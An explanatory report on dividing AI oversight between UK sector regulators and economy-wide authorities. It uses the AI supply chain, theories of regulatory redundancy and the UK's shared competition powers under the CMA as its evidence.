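# Dividing AI oversight between sector regulators and economy-wide authorities

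## Why is it unclear who should oversee AI?

Public bodies oversee artificial intelligence (AI) by setting rules for the firms that build and use it, checking compliance and acting on breaches. In Britain, this work falls mainly to regulators that are older than the technology. Some oversee one industry, such as banking or broadcasting, while others apply one body of law, such as data protection, to every industry. At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. This division works well enough for a technology that stays inside one industry, but *general-purpose models* are used across many. These AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many kinds of task, and any number of firms can build products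 on the same one.

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. Three software firms build products on it: a lending assistant that helps a bank assess loan applications, a triage tool that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, and a screener that sorts CVs for an employer. The developer then releases a flawed update that makes the model give lower scores to text in non-native English. The bank refuses a borrower who had a sound explanation for an irregular income. The hospital leaves a patient with chest pain waiting, and the employer never sees a qualified candidate's application. The same flaw harmed all three people, but none of them has any way of knowing about the other two.

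### From developer to deployer

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as a network of organisations with links that matter to building or using AI. An organisation is *upstream* of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's work with AI, and the recipient is *downstream*. Three organisations matter in the example: the *developer* trains the model, the *integrator* builds a product on it, and the *deployer* (the bank, hospital or employer) uses the product.

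Real chains are more complicated. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations with ties to one another. The true network must be larger, since private deals don't appear in public documents. One company can also have several roles in the network. OpenAI, for example, does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

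A flaw in an AI model can pass down this supply chain without a warning to the organisations that use the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes (trains further) a language model from another organisation. The paper warns that where organisations in such a chain communicate badly, one faulty model update can affect countless products downstream. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a warning may never arrive, all of which could apply to the app. The model's developer may know from its own tests that the model handles non-native English poorly, but keep the results confidential. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from combining the model with something else, such as the form on which a hospital's patients describe their symptoms, and so appear only once the hospital starts using the app.

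Contracts can settle some of this between the firms. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) treats the difficulty as largely one of drafting. It says that existing contract law still applies, but that with so many participants it may be much harder than in an ordinary software dispute to determine who controlled an output, so the parties should allocate responsibility clearly beforehand. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, however, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk. A contract between developer and bank is also little use to the refused borrower, who is not a party to it.

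What a regulator can do about the flaw therefore depends on the link at which the law lets it act.

| Link | Finance regulator | Medical-device regulator | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Seldom: the developer usually carries on no regulated financial activity | Seldom: a general-purpose model has no stated medical purpose | Yes, where training uses personal data |
| Integrator | Mostly through the bank, which must manage its suppliers | Yes: this firm markets the triage tool | Yes, where it handles personal data |
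| Deployer | Yes: the bank | Limited: other bodies inspect hospitals | Yes, where it handles personal data |

A financial regulator has authority over the banks that use AI, but not necessarily over the companies that supply it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined this problem in *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review states that firms stay accountable for outcomes even where they do not control how a model behaves or changes, in a passage quoted in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, by the law firm Slaughter and May. A bank can therefore be accountable for a fault it did not cause and cannot fix. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, responded to the review that when a firm, a technology provider and a model all affect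 what happens to a customer, it can be difficult to identify where the risk arose and who could reasonably have prevented it. Mills recommended that the FCA examine, within three to six months, the general-purpose models that operate outside its perimeter, the legal boundary of what it regulates.

Regulators' one route further up the supply chain is through the UK government, which can designate a supplier to the financial sector as a *critical third party*. The supplier then comes under the joint oversight of the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisor of banks and insurers. The first four designations, in July 2026, went to the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Five more followed in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury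 designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). But the regime is meant for suppliers whose disruption or failure could harm financial stability, so it is an awkward fit for a model that runs without interruption but marks down some borrowers unnoticed.

Medical-device law applies one step further up the supply chain than the bank's rules do. It generally binds the firm that puts a product on the market for a medical purpose, so the maker of the triage tool must show that it is safe for that use. The law normally doesn't cover the model's developer, who makes no medical claim for the model.

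The data protection authority can act at every stage of the AI supply chain, but only where an organisation processes personal data. William Malcolm of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told MPs and peers that its remit runs from model training to the apps on a phone. In the hearing published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), he also conceded that it is often hard to see where in the chain a decision is taken, or even whether it is taken in the UK.

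The CV screener has no column in the table because hiring is not an industry and has no regulator of its own. A rejected candidate has to rely on data protection law and equality law, which in Britain applies to both employers and service providers.

If every regulator in the example did its job, the bank would probably change its assistant, the device maker would adjust its triage tool and the employer would drop the screener, but the flaw would remain in the model and could affect the next product built on it. For some risks, it is clearly better to fix the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act that focuses on AI systems acting on a user's behalf, argues that preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than having every downstream developer add overlapping safeguards. The argument is weaker for harms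 that depend on context. Whether a low score for a patient's wording is dangerous depends on what the hospital does with the score, and a health regulator is better placed to judge that than a body that knows only the model.

### Gaps, duplication and inconsistency

An *economy-wide authority*, sometimes called a horizontal authority, is a public body that applies one kind of rule to every industry. In the example, the data protection authority can examine the personal data in all three products. A *sector regulator* oversees one industry, usually under several statutory duties. The finance regulator can examine how the lending assistant treats borrowers, but it has no authority over the triage tool.

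Dividing work between the two kinds of body can go wrong in three ways. The first is a *gap*, a risk that no regulator has the power, duty or capacity to deal with. The faulty update is an example because no UK regulator can require evidence that a model is safe before its developer releases it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the absence of such evidence and of any power to halt deployment.

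*Duplication* occurs when two or more regulators impose separate demands on a firm for the same risk. The bank might write one assessment of biased scoring for the finance regulator, to show that it treats customers fairly, and a second with much the same content for the data protection authority. Two assessments are not always wasteful. Malcolm expected the documents that regulators require to add up to a coherent picture, and they may do so when each covers a different risk.

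*Inconsistency* means that regulators give conflicting answers on the same conduct, or treat like cases differently. Data protection law requires firms to hold no more personal data than they need. But the employer needs to know which candidates are non-native speakers to find out whether the CV screener marks them down. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that, at least sometimes, "the more you minimise the data, the more bias you create". A single authority can weigh that trade-off itself, but separate privacy and equality authorities could each give advice that is correct under its own law, leaving the employer unable to follow both.

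Gaps need closer attention, because they have three different causes and look alike from outside: nothing happens.

The most obvious cause is that in some areas no regulator has the legal power to act. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights early in its hearing that he could not think of anything that all the regulators present failed to cover. Later in the session he named disinformation that is false but legal, which Ofcom cannot act on and which, as far as he knew, no other UK body regulates. If a regulator's own specialist needs prompting to find a gap, other gaps of this kind have probably gone unnoticed. Access to models is another gap. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that it depends on developers' voluntary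 cooperation.

There can also be a gap in oversight when a power exists but nobody has a duty to use it. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* records the House of Commons Treasury Committee's finding that the government had not designated any critical third parties, although the law on them had been in place for more than a year. The regulators could not oversee suppliers until ministers designated them. Ministers were free to wait, and the committee could only urge them to act.

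The remaining cause is lack of capacity. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has strong powers to gather evidence of discrimination, including by an employer's CV screener. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, while its responsibilities grew. As chair, she has an interest in asking for more money, but the budget freeze is easy to check.

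These causes need different remedies. Parliament can close a gap in regulators' powers with a new law. That law would do little for a regulator that already has the powers but lacks the obligation or the staff to use them, and it might make matters worse by adding to the regulator's tasks.

### Rules in advance and enforcement afterwards

Regulators also differ in when they act. *Advance rules*, or *ex ante* rules, require a firm to take certain steps before any harm occurs, such as obtaining a licence, testing a product or keeping certain records. In *enforcement after the fact*, or *ex post* enforcement, the authority investigates conduct that has already taken place, decides whether the firm broke a general prohibition, and may fine it or order it to change.

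No company may sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, suggested AI as a direct analogy because it is also a big business capable of great good and great damage. Breeze offered electricity as another analogy. If AI is likewise a technology that goes into everything, governments would ordinarily leave it to the regulators of the industries where its effects are most acute. For now, Britain is closer to the second approach, since neither the EHRC nor the ICO can refuse approval to a new AI product. Organisations must consult the ICO before some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

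In the example, an advance rule might have required the developer to test its update on non-native English before release, which would have protected all three people. But someone would have had to think of that test beforehand, and developers of harmless products would also have had to pay for it. Such rules can also come late. Stephenson said that live facial recognition was first used in Britain in 2016 and that the government was only beginning to look at regulating it a decade later.

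Enforcement after the fact doesn't require anyone to predict harms, because it starts from a harm that has occurred. But someone has to notice the harm, and a borrower who is refused a loan sees only the refusal. Even a person who notices may not be able to get a remedy. The EHRC supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. According to Stephenson, the software was worse at recognising black faces, and the driver had no clear remedy short of a court case that he could not have afforded alone. The difficulty grows with each firm in the supply chain, and an authority could spend years establishing which one to pursue.

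Many sector regulators can either write a condition into a firm's licence or investigate the firm under a general law. Because the condition is often quicker, a regulator may not use a power it shares with other authorities.

### Why competition law is a useful test

AI oversight is too new to have much of a record, so evidence on how to divide it has to come from elsewhere. Competition law is a good source. It forbids the same conduct, such as fixing prices with a rival, in every industry. Since 2000, Britain has let several sector regulators enforce it alongside an economy-wide competition authority, an arrangement known as *concurrency*. Auditors and the competition authority have repeatedly counted the cases and asked why there were so few.

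The record is especially useful for understanding gaps in oversight. All of these regulators had the legal power to act, so a shortage of cases must have another explanation, such as weak incentives to use that power, a lack of staff, or few breaches to find. The record is less useful for understanding the AI supply chain. A regulator that enforces competition law in the energy industry usually deals with companies it already knows and licenses, but the firm best able to correct a faulty AI model may hold no licence from any of the regulators whose industries the model affects.

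## What are the ways to divide duties, and how does each fail?

Concurrency is one of five broad arrangements for dividing regulators' duties. A government can instead leave AI to sector regulators alone or put a central regulator in charge. It can have a central body write standards for sector regulators to enforce. Or it can split the work by layer, so that a central body oversees AI models and sector regulators oversee their uses.

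In *Designing Agencies*, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2011) restates two distinctions from his 2006 article. *Exclusivity* concerns whether one agency or several may act on the same matter. *Completeness* concerns whether a law covers the whole field or only part of it. Agencies with authority over the same matter have overlapping jurisdiction. When no agency has authority over a matter, Gersen calls this *underlap*, which is one cause of a gap. A country can have overlap and underlap at once. In the example of the faulty update, two regulators can examine the bank's lending assistant, but no regulator can vet the model before its release.

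Some sharing of duties is normal. The average American law gives duties to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Biber (2012) expects the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up to be permanent. The table shows how each arrangement usually works, though a legislature can vary the details.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who settles disputes | Failure it invites |
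|---|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | The regulator of the industry where the harm appears | The courts or the legislature | Gaps between industries, and inconsistency |
| One central regulator | The central regulator | Its own leadership | Thin knowledge of each industry, and nobody to catch what it misses |
| Shared powers | Either body, unless they agree on a lead authority | The two bodies by agreement, a court, or whichever body has the last word in law | Each waits for the other, or both act |
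| Central standards, sector enforcement | The central body writes the standard, then sector regulators enforce it | Usually the central body, on what the standard means | Weak or uneven enforcement |
| Split by layer | The central body for the AI model, a sector regulator for each use | A body that the law names, or else the courts | Harms that arise only when a model and a use combine |

### The arrangements at work

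American food safety regulators have separate territories. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for almost all food, but the Department of Agriculture covers meat, poultry and processed eggs. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) counts fifteen federal agencies with some part in the system and cites a 2008 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources". In American financial regulation before the reforms of 2010, one product could fall under several regulators while certain firms that were not banks fell under none. An AI developer is in much the same position as those firms, because it affects a regulated industry without belonging to it.

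Separate territories also let some firms choose their regulator. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) argues that Congress overlooked a possible remedy in American banking, creating more overlap so that no institution could choose the weakest regulator as its only supervisor. An AI firm might similarly market a triage tool as general health information to keep it outside medical-device law.

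A single central regulator would remove the boundaries between territories but might not end the disputes. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress combined all or part of 22 federal departments and agencies into the new Department of Homeland Security. Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over drug and immigration enforcement continued, and that the auditor saw a risk that investigations would be duplicated and officers endangered. Gersen gives a general reason why a chief may not solve such problems. The chief depends on information from specialist units, and each unit can slant its reports towards the outcome it prefers.

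A merger can still be worthwhile. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model of an agency with competing missions. In the model, staff perform worse when they are unsure which goal comes first, but one agency can do better than two if the tasks that serve those goals need close coordination. On this reasoning, a central AI regulator would be most useful for problems with the same fix in every industry, and least useful for those that require knowledge of one industry.

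When two bodies share powers, either may take a case, so they need a way to decide who leads. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but the department can bring criminal cases, while the FTC tends to seek changes in future conduct. For prescription drug advertising, the FTC and the FDA agreed in 1954 that only one of them would start action against a given party unless the public interest required otherwise.

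Without such an agreement, the dispute may end up in court. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes a lawsuit between the American energy and futures regulators over which of them had authority. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* says judges can either give each agency exclusive authority over part of the field or ask the other agencies for their views before accepting one agency's reading of the law. Exclusive authority gives firms a clear answer, but it removes the second regulator that the legislature may have wanted.

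Duties can be divided by function, with a central body setting standards that other regulators apply. Under American nuclear waste law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on radioactive releases, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not license a waste repository on terms inconsistent with them. For AI, a central body might define an acceptable test for biased scoring, which the finance regulator would then apply to banks. *The Functions of Overlapping Pollution Control Federalism*, a chapter on American pollution law, argues for distinguishing between regulatory functions when judging how far authority should overlap. Setting a single standard can save effort even when several bodies carry out the inspections.

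This arrangement can fail because the body that writes a standard does not control the staff who enforce it. A finance regulator busy with failing banks could give the bias test its lowest priority. The two bodies may also disagree about what a standard means. In American workplace safety, the Department of Labor sets and enforces standards while a separate commission hears employers' challenges. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that the department's reading should prevail when the two read the rules differently. A law on AI standards could specify in advance whose reading prevails.

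A split by layer assigns the AI model to one body and its uses to others. When an integrator builds a product on a language model, for example, a different body regulates the product. The European Union has adopted a version of this split. It would handle the faulty update well, because the central body could have the developer correct it once for all three products.

Dividing duties by layer, with a central body overseeing models and sector regulators overseeing their uses, works less well for a harm that neither layer produces alone. Suppose a model passes every general test, and a hospital's form is harmless with another model, but together they misread patients who describe pain indirectly. The central body could call this a problem of use, and the health regulator could call it a problem of the model. Someone therefore needs residual jurisdiction, meaning responsibility for whatever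 the law has assigned to nobody else. American financial reform offers a partial precedent. In 2010 Congress kept most of its separate regulators but set up a council of them to deal with risks to the whole system, which Freeman and Rossi describe as an arbiter when the regulators disagree.

### What a second regulator adds

The case for deliberate overlap comes from engineering. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau describes an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argues that public administration could also gain from such spare capacity, which reformers tended to treat as waste. Landau draws on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a system can be reliable even if its parts are not, provided it has enough of them.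 Landau says the chance of failure falls exponentially as parts are added, so large gains in reliability may come at a manageable cost, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022).

Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in a book on redundancy in government. In an extract on the website Farnam Street, he illustrates it with car brakes. If each of two independent brake circuits fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces the chance of having no brakes to one in a thousand.

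Two regulators searching independently can detect more violations than one. Suppose 100 employers use screening software that breaks discrimination law, and each regulator detects half of all violations. The first finds 50 employers, and the second finds 25 of the 50 that the first missed, which brings the total to 75. In general, if each regulator detects a share *p* of violations, two independent ones together detect a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)².

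A second regulator also makes improper influence harder, since an interest group has to win over two bodies. That holds only if each can act without the other. Freeman and Rossi point out that where every agency has a veto, capturing one may be enough to block action.

### When regulators rely on one another

Gersen objects to the engineering argument for redundancy because officials, unlike brake circuits, may relax when a backup is present. Officials respond to what other agencies do, and legislators often see only the joint result, so they cannot easily tell which agency did the work.

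A regulator might hold back because some of its work would duplicate the other's. If the first regulator already finds 50 of the 100 employers, half of the cases that the second regulator finds would have come to light anyway. The second regulator does the work of finding 50 cases but adds only 25. Its managers could reasonably decide to assign the staff to other work, and the first regulator's managers could reason the same way.

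If each then halves its detection rate to 25%, the first finds 25 employers and the second finds a quarter of the remaining 75, or about 19. Together they find about 44, fewer than the 50 that one regulator found alone. To find 50 together, each needs a rate of about 29% (the solution to 1 − (1 − *p*)² = 0.5). Each regulator can therefore lose about two-fifths of its detection rate before the public would have been better off with one.

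Even if neither regulator slackens, splitting one regulator's budget equally between two gives the same 44%, assuming detection rises in proportion to spending, because the two sometimes spend money finding the same employer. Adding regulators can make up for the loss, and three at 25% would find about 58%. But this works only if the third has its own funding and the other two do not reduce their effort further in response.

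*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models this problem formally. Earlier work took agencies' behaviour as given. In Ting's model, a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agencies to assign to a task. The agencies, whose goals may differ from the principal's, then choose their own policy or level of effort.

Ting finds that extra agencies can help when the agencies' aims differ from the principal's. They help less if even one agency has aims close to the principal's, and several agencies may then achieve less than one would, because each benefits if the work gets done but would prefer another to do it. Applied to AI, the result suggests that a legislature has a good reason to appoint a second regulator if it suspects the first of being too close to the industry. The reason is weaker if the first regulator is willing but short of staff, because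 the money for a second might do more good if spent on the first.

Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the principal can take away the first one's jurisdiction, because the threat itself may produce effort. Gersen builds on this idea to suggest that overlap can work as a contest. If two agencies share a field, the legislature can later give sole authority to whichever has invested in expertise, and the prospect of gaining or losing jurisdiction would make them less tempted to wait. He acknowledges the danger that agencies will race to act first. A contest also depends on a legislature that pays attention and is prepared to carry out the threat.

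Even partial reliance on other reviewers can do harm. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* compares successive stages of political review to a memo that circulates among university administrators, each of whom expects another to read it closely. Game theory predicts that reviewers in this position will check only some of the time. The system therefore usually works, which makes its failures hard to foresee.

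Evidence on how agencies behave in practice is less direct than the theory. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that when two agencies are given the same duty, the most common result is that one abdicates it. British regulators with shared competition powers also deferred to one another. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, tested a different drawback of overlap, using data on Chinese public-private partnerships, which are projects that private contractors carry out with the state. More redundancy among government bodies went with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. This supports the complaint about duplication but does not settle whether the extra bodies caught more wrongdoing. None of these works measures detection rates before and after a second regulator arrives.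 The rates of 50% and 25% are illustrations, and the real fall in effort could be larger or smaller.

### When both miss the same cases

The total of 75% depends on the two regulators missing different things. In Gersen's summary of the engineering view, duplication reduces failure particularly when the agencies' efforts and errors are uncorrelated. *Redundancy Killers*, an engineering paper, distinguishes two ways failures become linked. One part's failure can cause another's, or an outside event can disable both.

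AI regulators with overlapping duties could fail together in two ways. If a data protection authority misses a problem, an equality regulator may close its own file because the authority found nothing, so the first failure causes the second. Both regulators could also lack the same evidence because the developer keeps its test results on non-native English confidential, and adding a third regulator would not supply it.

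The table compares four cases, each again starting with 100 violations, of which one regulator alone finds 50. In the third row, 40 of the violations are invisible to both regulators, and the regulators search independently among the other 60.

| How the regulators' findings relate | Total if each finds 50 | Total if each finds 25 | Number each must find to equal one regulator's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
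| They never find the same case | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| They search independently | 75 | 44 | 29 |
| Neither can see 40 of the cases | 58 | 40 | 36 |
| They find and miss exactly the same cases | 50 | 25 | 50 |

If neither regulator can see 40 of the cases, a second regulator at full effort adds only about eight, and a much smaller loss of effort would wipe out that gain. If both always find the same cases, the second adds nothing, and the public is worse off if both reduce their effort at all. Access to a developer's tests might then help more than another regulator, because it would let the existing regulators see violations that are now hidden from them.

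The top row shows what an agreed division of labour could achieve. If two regulators share their lists of employers and never search the same one, they match a single regulator even if each makes only half the effort. No real pair would reach the full 100, but dividing up the cases saves the effort that independent regulators spend finding the same ones.

### Tools for coordination

Freeman and Rossi prefer the term *shared regulatory space* to "redundancy", because agencies with related duties rarely do exactly the same thing. They usually favour coordinating agencies over merging them, and they group the methods of coordination into consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and central review by the White House.

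Consultation laws vary in strength. The weakest merely allow one agency to ask for another's opinion, while others require it to respond publicly to the other's recommendations. American hydropower law goes further by requiring the energy regulator to follow other agencies' recommendations unless it publishes findings that they conflict with its legal duties. The strongest laws give the other agency a veto, so no decision is final until it agrees. A law that required both a privacy and an equality authority to approve every CV screener would make it harder for either to overlook the other's concerns, but it would also let either block the product indefinitely.

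Freeman and Rossi match these tools to problems. Consultation suits agencies with different missions, whose staff might otherwise ignore useful information. Joint rules suit agencies with overlapping or closely related functions, and they give firms one set of requirements that a court can enforce. Written agreements are quick and flexible, so they suit internal matters such as which agency leads on a case or who may see whose data. But courts generally cannot enforce them, and an agency that dislikes an agreement can stop cooperating.

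A signed agreement between agencies may achieve little, as happened with permits for power lines across federal land. In 2005 Congress told the Department of Energy to coordinate the permits. The department and eight other agencies signed an agreement the following year, but companies still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009, after months of negotiation, nine agencies signed a replacement that named a lead agency for each kind of project, set deadlines and created a single record for all agencies to use. Freeman and Rossi conclude that where agencies are in serious conflict or unwilling to act, someone above them has to push them.

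Freeman and Rossi also expect coordination to reduce agencies' reliance on one another, since officials who work closely with another agency can see whether it is doing its share. This is plausible, though they recognise that close colleagues may be reluctant to criticise one another. Joint work can also make two agencies more likely to make the same mistake. When the EPA and the American road safety agency wrote joint rules on vehicle emissions and fuel economy, they pooled data and adopted common inputs, but each kept its own model for estimating costs and benefits. A mistake in the shared data could have misled both agencies, but comparing their models might have revealed a mistake in one of them. Two AI regulators could similarly share a developer's documents but test the AI model separately.

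## How do the UK's shared competition powers work?

Legislation now determines much of how British authorities divide competition cases, but the sharing began as a compromise. When the government privatised British Telecom in 1984, it created a telecoms regulator, Oftel. In Oxera's *Concurrent competition powers for UK economic regulators*, the economist Jon Stern recounts a proposal to give Oftel all competition responsibilities for the industry. The minister in charge of competition policy objected, so Oftel shared those responsibilities with the Office of Fair Trading, then the economy-wide competition authority.

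The Competition Act 1998 and the Enterprise Act 2002 contain the shared powers. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 tightened the rules for sharing them, after complaints that sector regulators rarely used the powers. The new rules took effect in April 2014, when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) replaced the Office of Fair Trading.

### Two prohibitions and a power to examine markets

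Chapter I of the Competition Act prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, such as price-fixing. Chapter II prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, for example by a network owner that shuts out rivals who depend on the network. Dominance itself is lawful, and many regulated firms are dominant because no rival would build a second network, such as another set of gas pipes.

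According to the CMA's guidance on the shared powers, *Regulated Industries* (2014), a sector regulator can demand documents, interview people connected with a firm, search premises, order the firm to change its conduct and fine it. It can also close a case by accepting binding promises from the firm, called *commitments*, without deciding whether the firm broke the law. Only the CMA can write the procedural rules and the guidance on fines, and sector regulators cannot prosecute the criminal cartel offence.

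A market can also work badly when no firm has broken the law, perhaps because customers find it too difficult to switch supplier. Under the Enterprise Act, the CMA or a sector regulator can carry out a *market study* to find out why. If either has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of the market prevents, restricts or distorts competition, it can make a *market investigation reference*. The CMA then examines the market in depth and can impose remedies. Ofcom referred cloud computing to the CMA in October 2023, and in July 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power.

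Eight sector regulators share these powers with the CMA. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) lists the areas in which each can use them.

| Regulator | Area of shared powers |
|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) | Airport operation and air traffic services in the UK |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial services in the UK, and claims management in Great Britain |
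| Northern Ireland Authority for Utility Regulation | Electricity, gas, water and sewerage in Northern Ireland |
| Ofcom | Broadcasting, electronic communications and post in the UK |
| Office of Rail and Road (ORR) | Railway services in the UK |
| Ofgem | Electricity and gas in Great Britain |
| Ofwat | Water and sewerage in England and Wales |
| Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) | Payment systems in the UK |

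The government plans to merge the PSR into the FCA and to replace Ofwat with a single water regulator. The PSR and Ofwat keep their powers until Parliament passes the necessary legislation.

These areas depend on the activity that an agreement or abuse concerns, so a regulator can act against a firm that holds no licence. Ofgem, for example, could pursue an unlicensed company for conduct connected with electricity supply. Some of the areas are narrow. The CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024) notes that the CAA's shared powers cover only some airport car parks and do not cover airlines' flights. The CMA can act in any industry, including against conduct outside a sector regulator's area.

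### Competition law or licence rules?

When a network owner refuses access to rivals, a regulator can often either require access through its own rules or investigate the refusal as a possible abuse of dominance. Ofcom faced this choice in 2021, when it concluded that BT had market power over the ducts and poles that carry telecoms cables. BT might refuse rivals access, offer them worse terms than its own business received, or overcharge them. Ofcom considered relying on the Competition Act but decided that rules set in advance would work faster and give rivals more certainty before they invested in networks. It required Openreach, BT's network business, to open its ducts and poles to rivals and controlled what it could charge.

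Competition law can also reach secret cartels that licence rules may not cover, and each decision can guide cases in other industries. It narrows what a regulator may consider. Ofgem has to consider matters such as security of supply when it regulates energy companies, but in a Competition Act case a regulator can consider such matters only if the CMA could too.

Since 2014, before making an enforcement order against a licence-holder, a regulator has had to consider whether it would be more appropriate to proceed under the Competition Act. If so, it cannot continue with licence enforcement. The CMA calls this the *primacy obligation*, and its details vary between regulators.

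It is often obvious whether a regulator should use the Competition Act. In March 2026 ORR found that Northern Trains had breached its licence over disability awareness training for staff. ORR considered the Competition Act, as the duty requires, and concluded that the failure could not amount to an infringement. The duty also largely does not cover the choice that Ofcom faced over BT, because it generally applies to enforcement and not to writing new rules. Ofcom set another five years of telecoms rules in March 2026, but it reported no case that triggered the duty in the year to that month.

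Before the reform took effect, the competition lawyer Angelene Duke (2014), in *Concurrency*, doubted that a duty merely to consider competition law was enough, and warned that regulators might pay it lip service. As one safeguard against a poor choice, the law lets the CMA investigate the same facts under the Competition Act even if a regulator has made a licence order.

### Who takes the case?

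Suppose a company that runs charging points for electric cars complains to Ofgem that the local electricity network sells cheaper connections to its own charging business. Ofgem knows the network, but the CMA may know more about charging points, which motorists also use at supermarkets and motorway services.

Under the CMA's guidance, Ofgem must tell the CMA within 15 working days of having reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, even if it has no plan to act. The guidance also states that neither body has to do anything further. Regulators therefore have to share their suspicions but don't have to investigate them, even when a complaint is well documented.

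If Ofgem wants to open a formal investigation, *The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014* require it to inform the CMA in writing. The two must then agree which of them will act before either can open the investigation. Afterwards, only the chosen authority can use its Competition Act powers in that case, which prevents duplication more firmly than the voluntary agreements between American agencies.

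The regulations do not define who should lead, but under the guidance the case goes to whichever authority is better placed. This depends on each authority's knowledge of the sector, its experience of the firms and of similar problems, and the number of sectors affected. The CMA can also be better placed when a precedent is needed. In the example, a dispute about the cost of connecting to the network would probably suit Ofgem, while a wider scheme to exclude rival charging companies might suit the CMA.

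If the CMA and Ofgem cannot agree within a "reasonable time" on which of them should take a case, the CMA must notify Ofgem that it will decide. Ofgem then has five working days to argue its position in writing, and the CMA must decide within ten working days of its notice. The CMA may take the case itself if satisfied that this would further the promotion of competition for the benefit of consumers. The CMA therefore decides a dispute to which it is a party. This guarantees a decision but gives a sector regulator little protection if the CMA wants the case.

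The regulations set the strict deadlines for disputes and transfers. The other deadlines come from the guidance, which sets out what the CMA expected its agreements with each regulator to contain.

| Step | Time limit | Where it is set |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the other authority about a suspected breach | Within 15 working days of having reasonable grounds | Guidance |
| Agree who will handle a complaint | No more than two months after the first authority receives it | Guidance |
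| Comment after the CMA gives notice that it will settle a dispute | Within 5 working days | Regulations |
| Settle the dispute | Within 10 working days of that notice | Regulations |
| Comment on a proposed transfer or takeover | At least 10 working days allowed | Regulations |
| Share a draft statement of objections | At least 15 working days before issuing it | Guidance |
| Share a draft of another main decision | At least 10 working days before issuing it | Guidance |

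### Checks on an open case

A case can move to another authority after it has been allocated. Two authorities can agree to transfer it, and the CMA can also take a case from a sector regulator without the regulator's agreement. The CMA then applies the same test as when it assigns itself a disputed case. The guidance suggests that a takeover might be justified if similar issues have arisen in several sectors and need a precedent, or if the regulator lacks the resources to continue. The CMA must first consult the regulator, and then hear from the firm under investigation (if it knows about the case) and anyone else the transfer would materially affect.

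The CMA's power to take over a case ends when the regulator issues a *statement of objections*, the formal document setting out why the authority provisionally believes a firm broke the law. After that, the case can move only if the regulator agrees. The cut-off protects a regulator that has done most of the work, but it makes it hard for the CMA to step in late. If the CMA first sees a serious problem in the draft statement, it may have only 15 working days before publication. It would have to allow at least ten for comments, leaving at most five to consult the regulator, notify the others and reach a decision. Regular contact can reveal problems earlier. By December 2024 the CMA had never used the power, and it said that discussion had resolved any inconsistencies.

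Authorities must also arrange to share drafts of later decisions, including a proposed fine, a set of commitments or a decision to drop a case. Other authorities with jurisdiction may comment, but the investigating authority decides. This review can catch legal errors without a second investigation, but an authority that sees only the finished draft is less likely to notice evidence that the investigators never collected.

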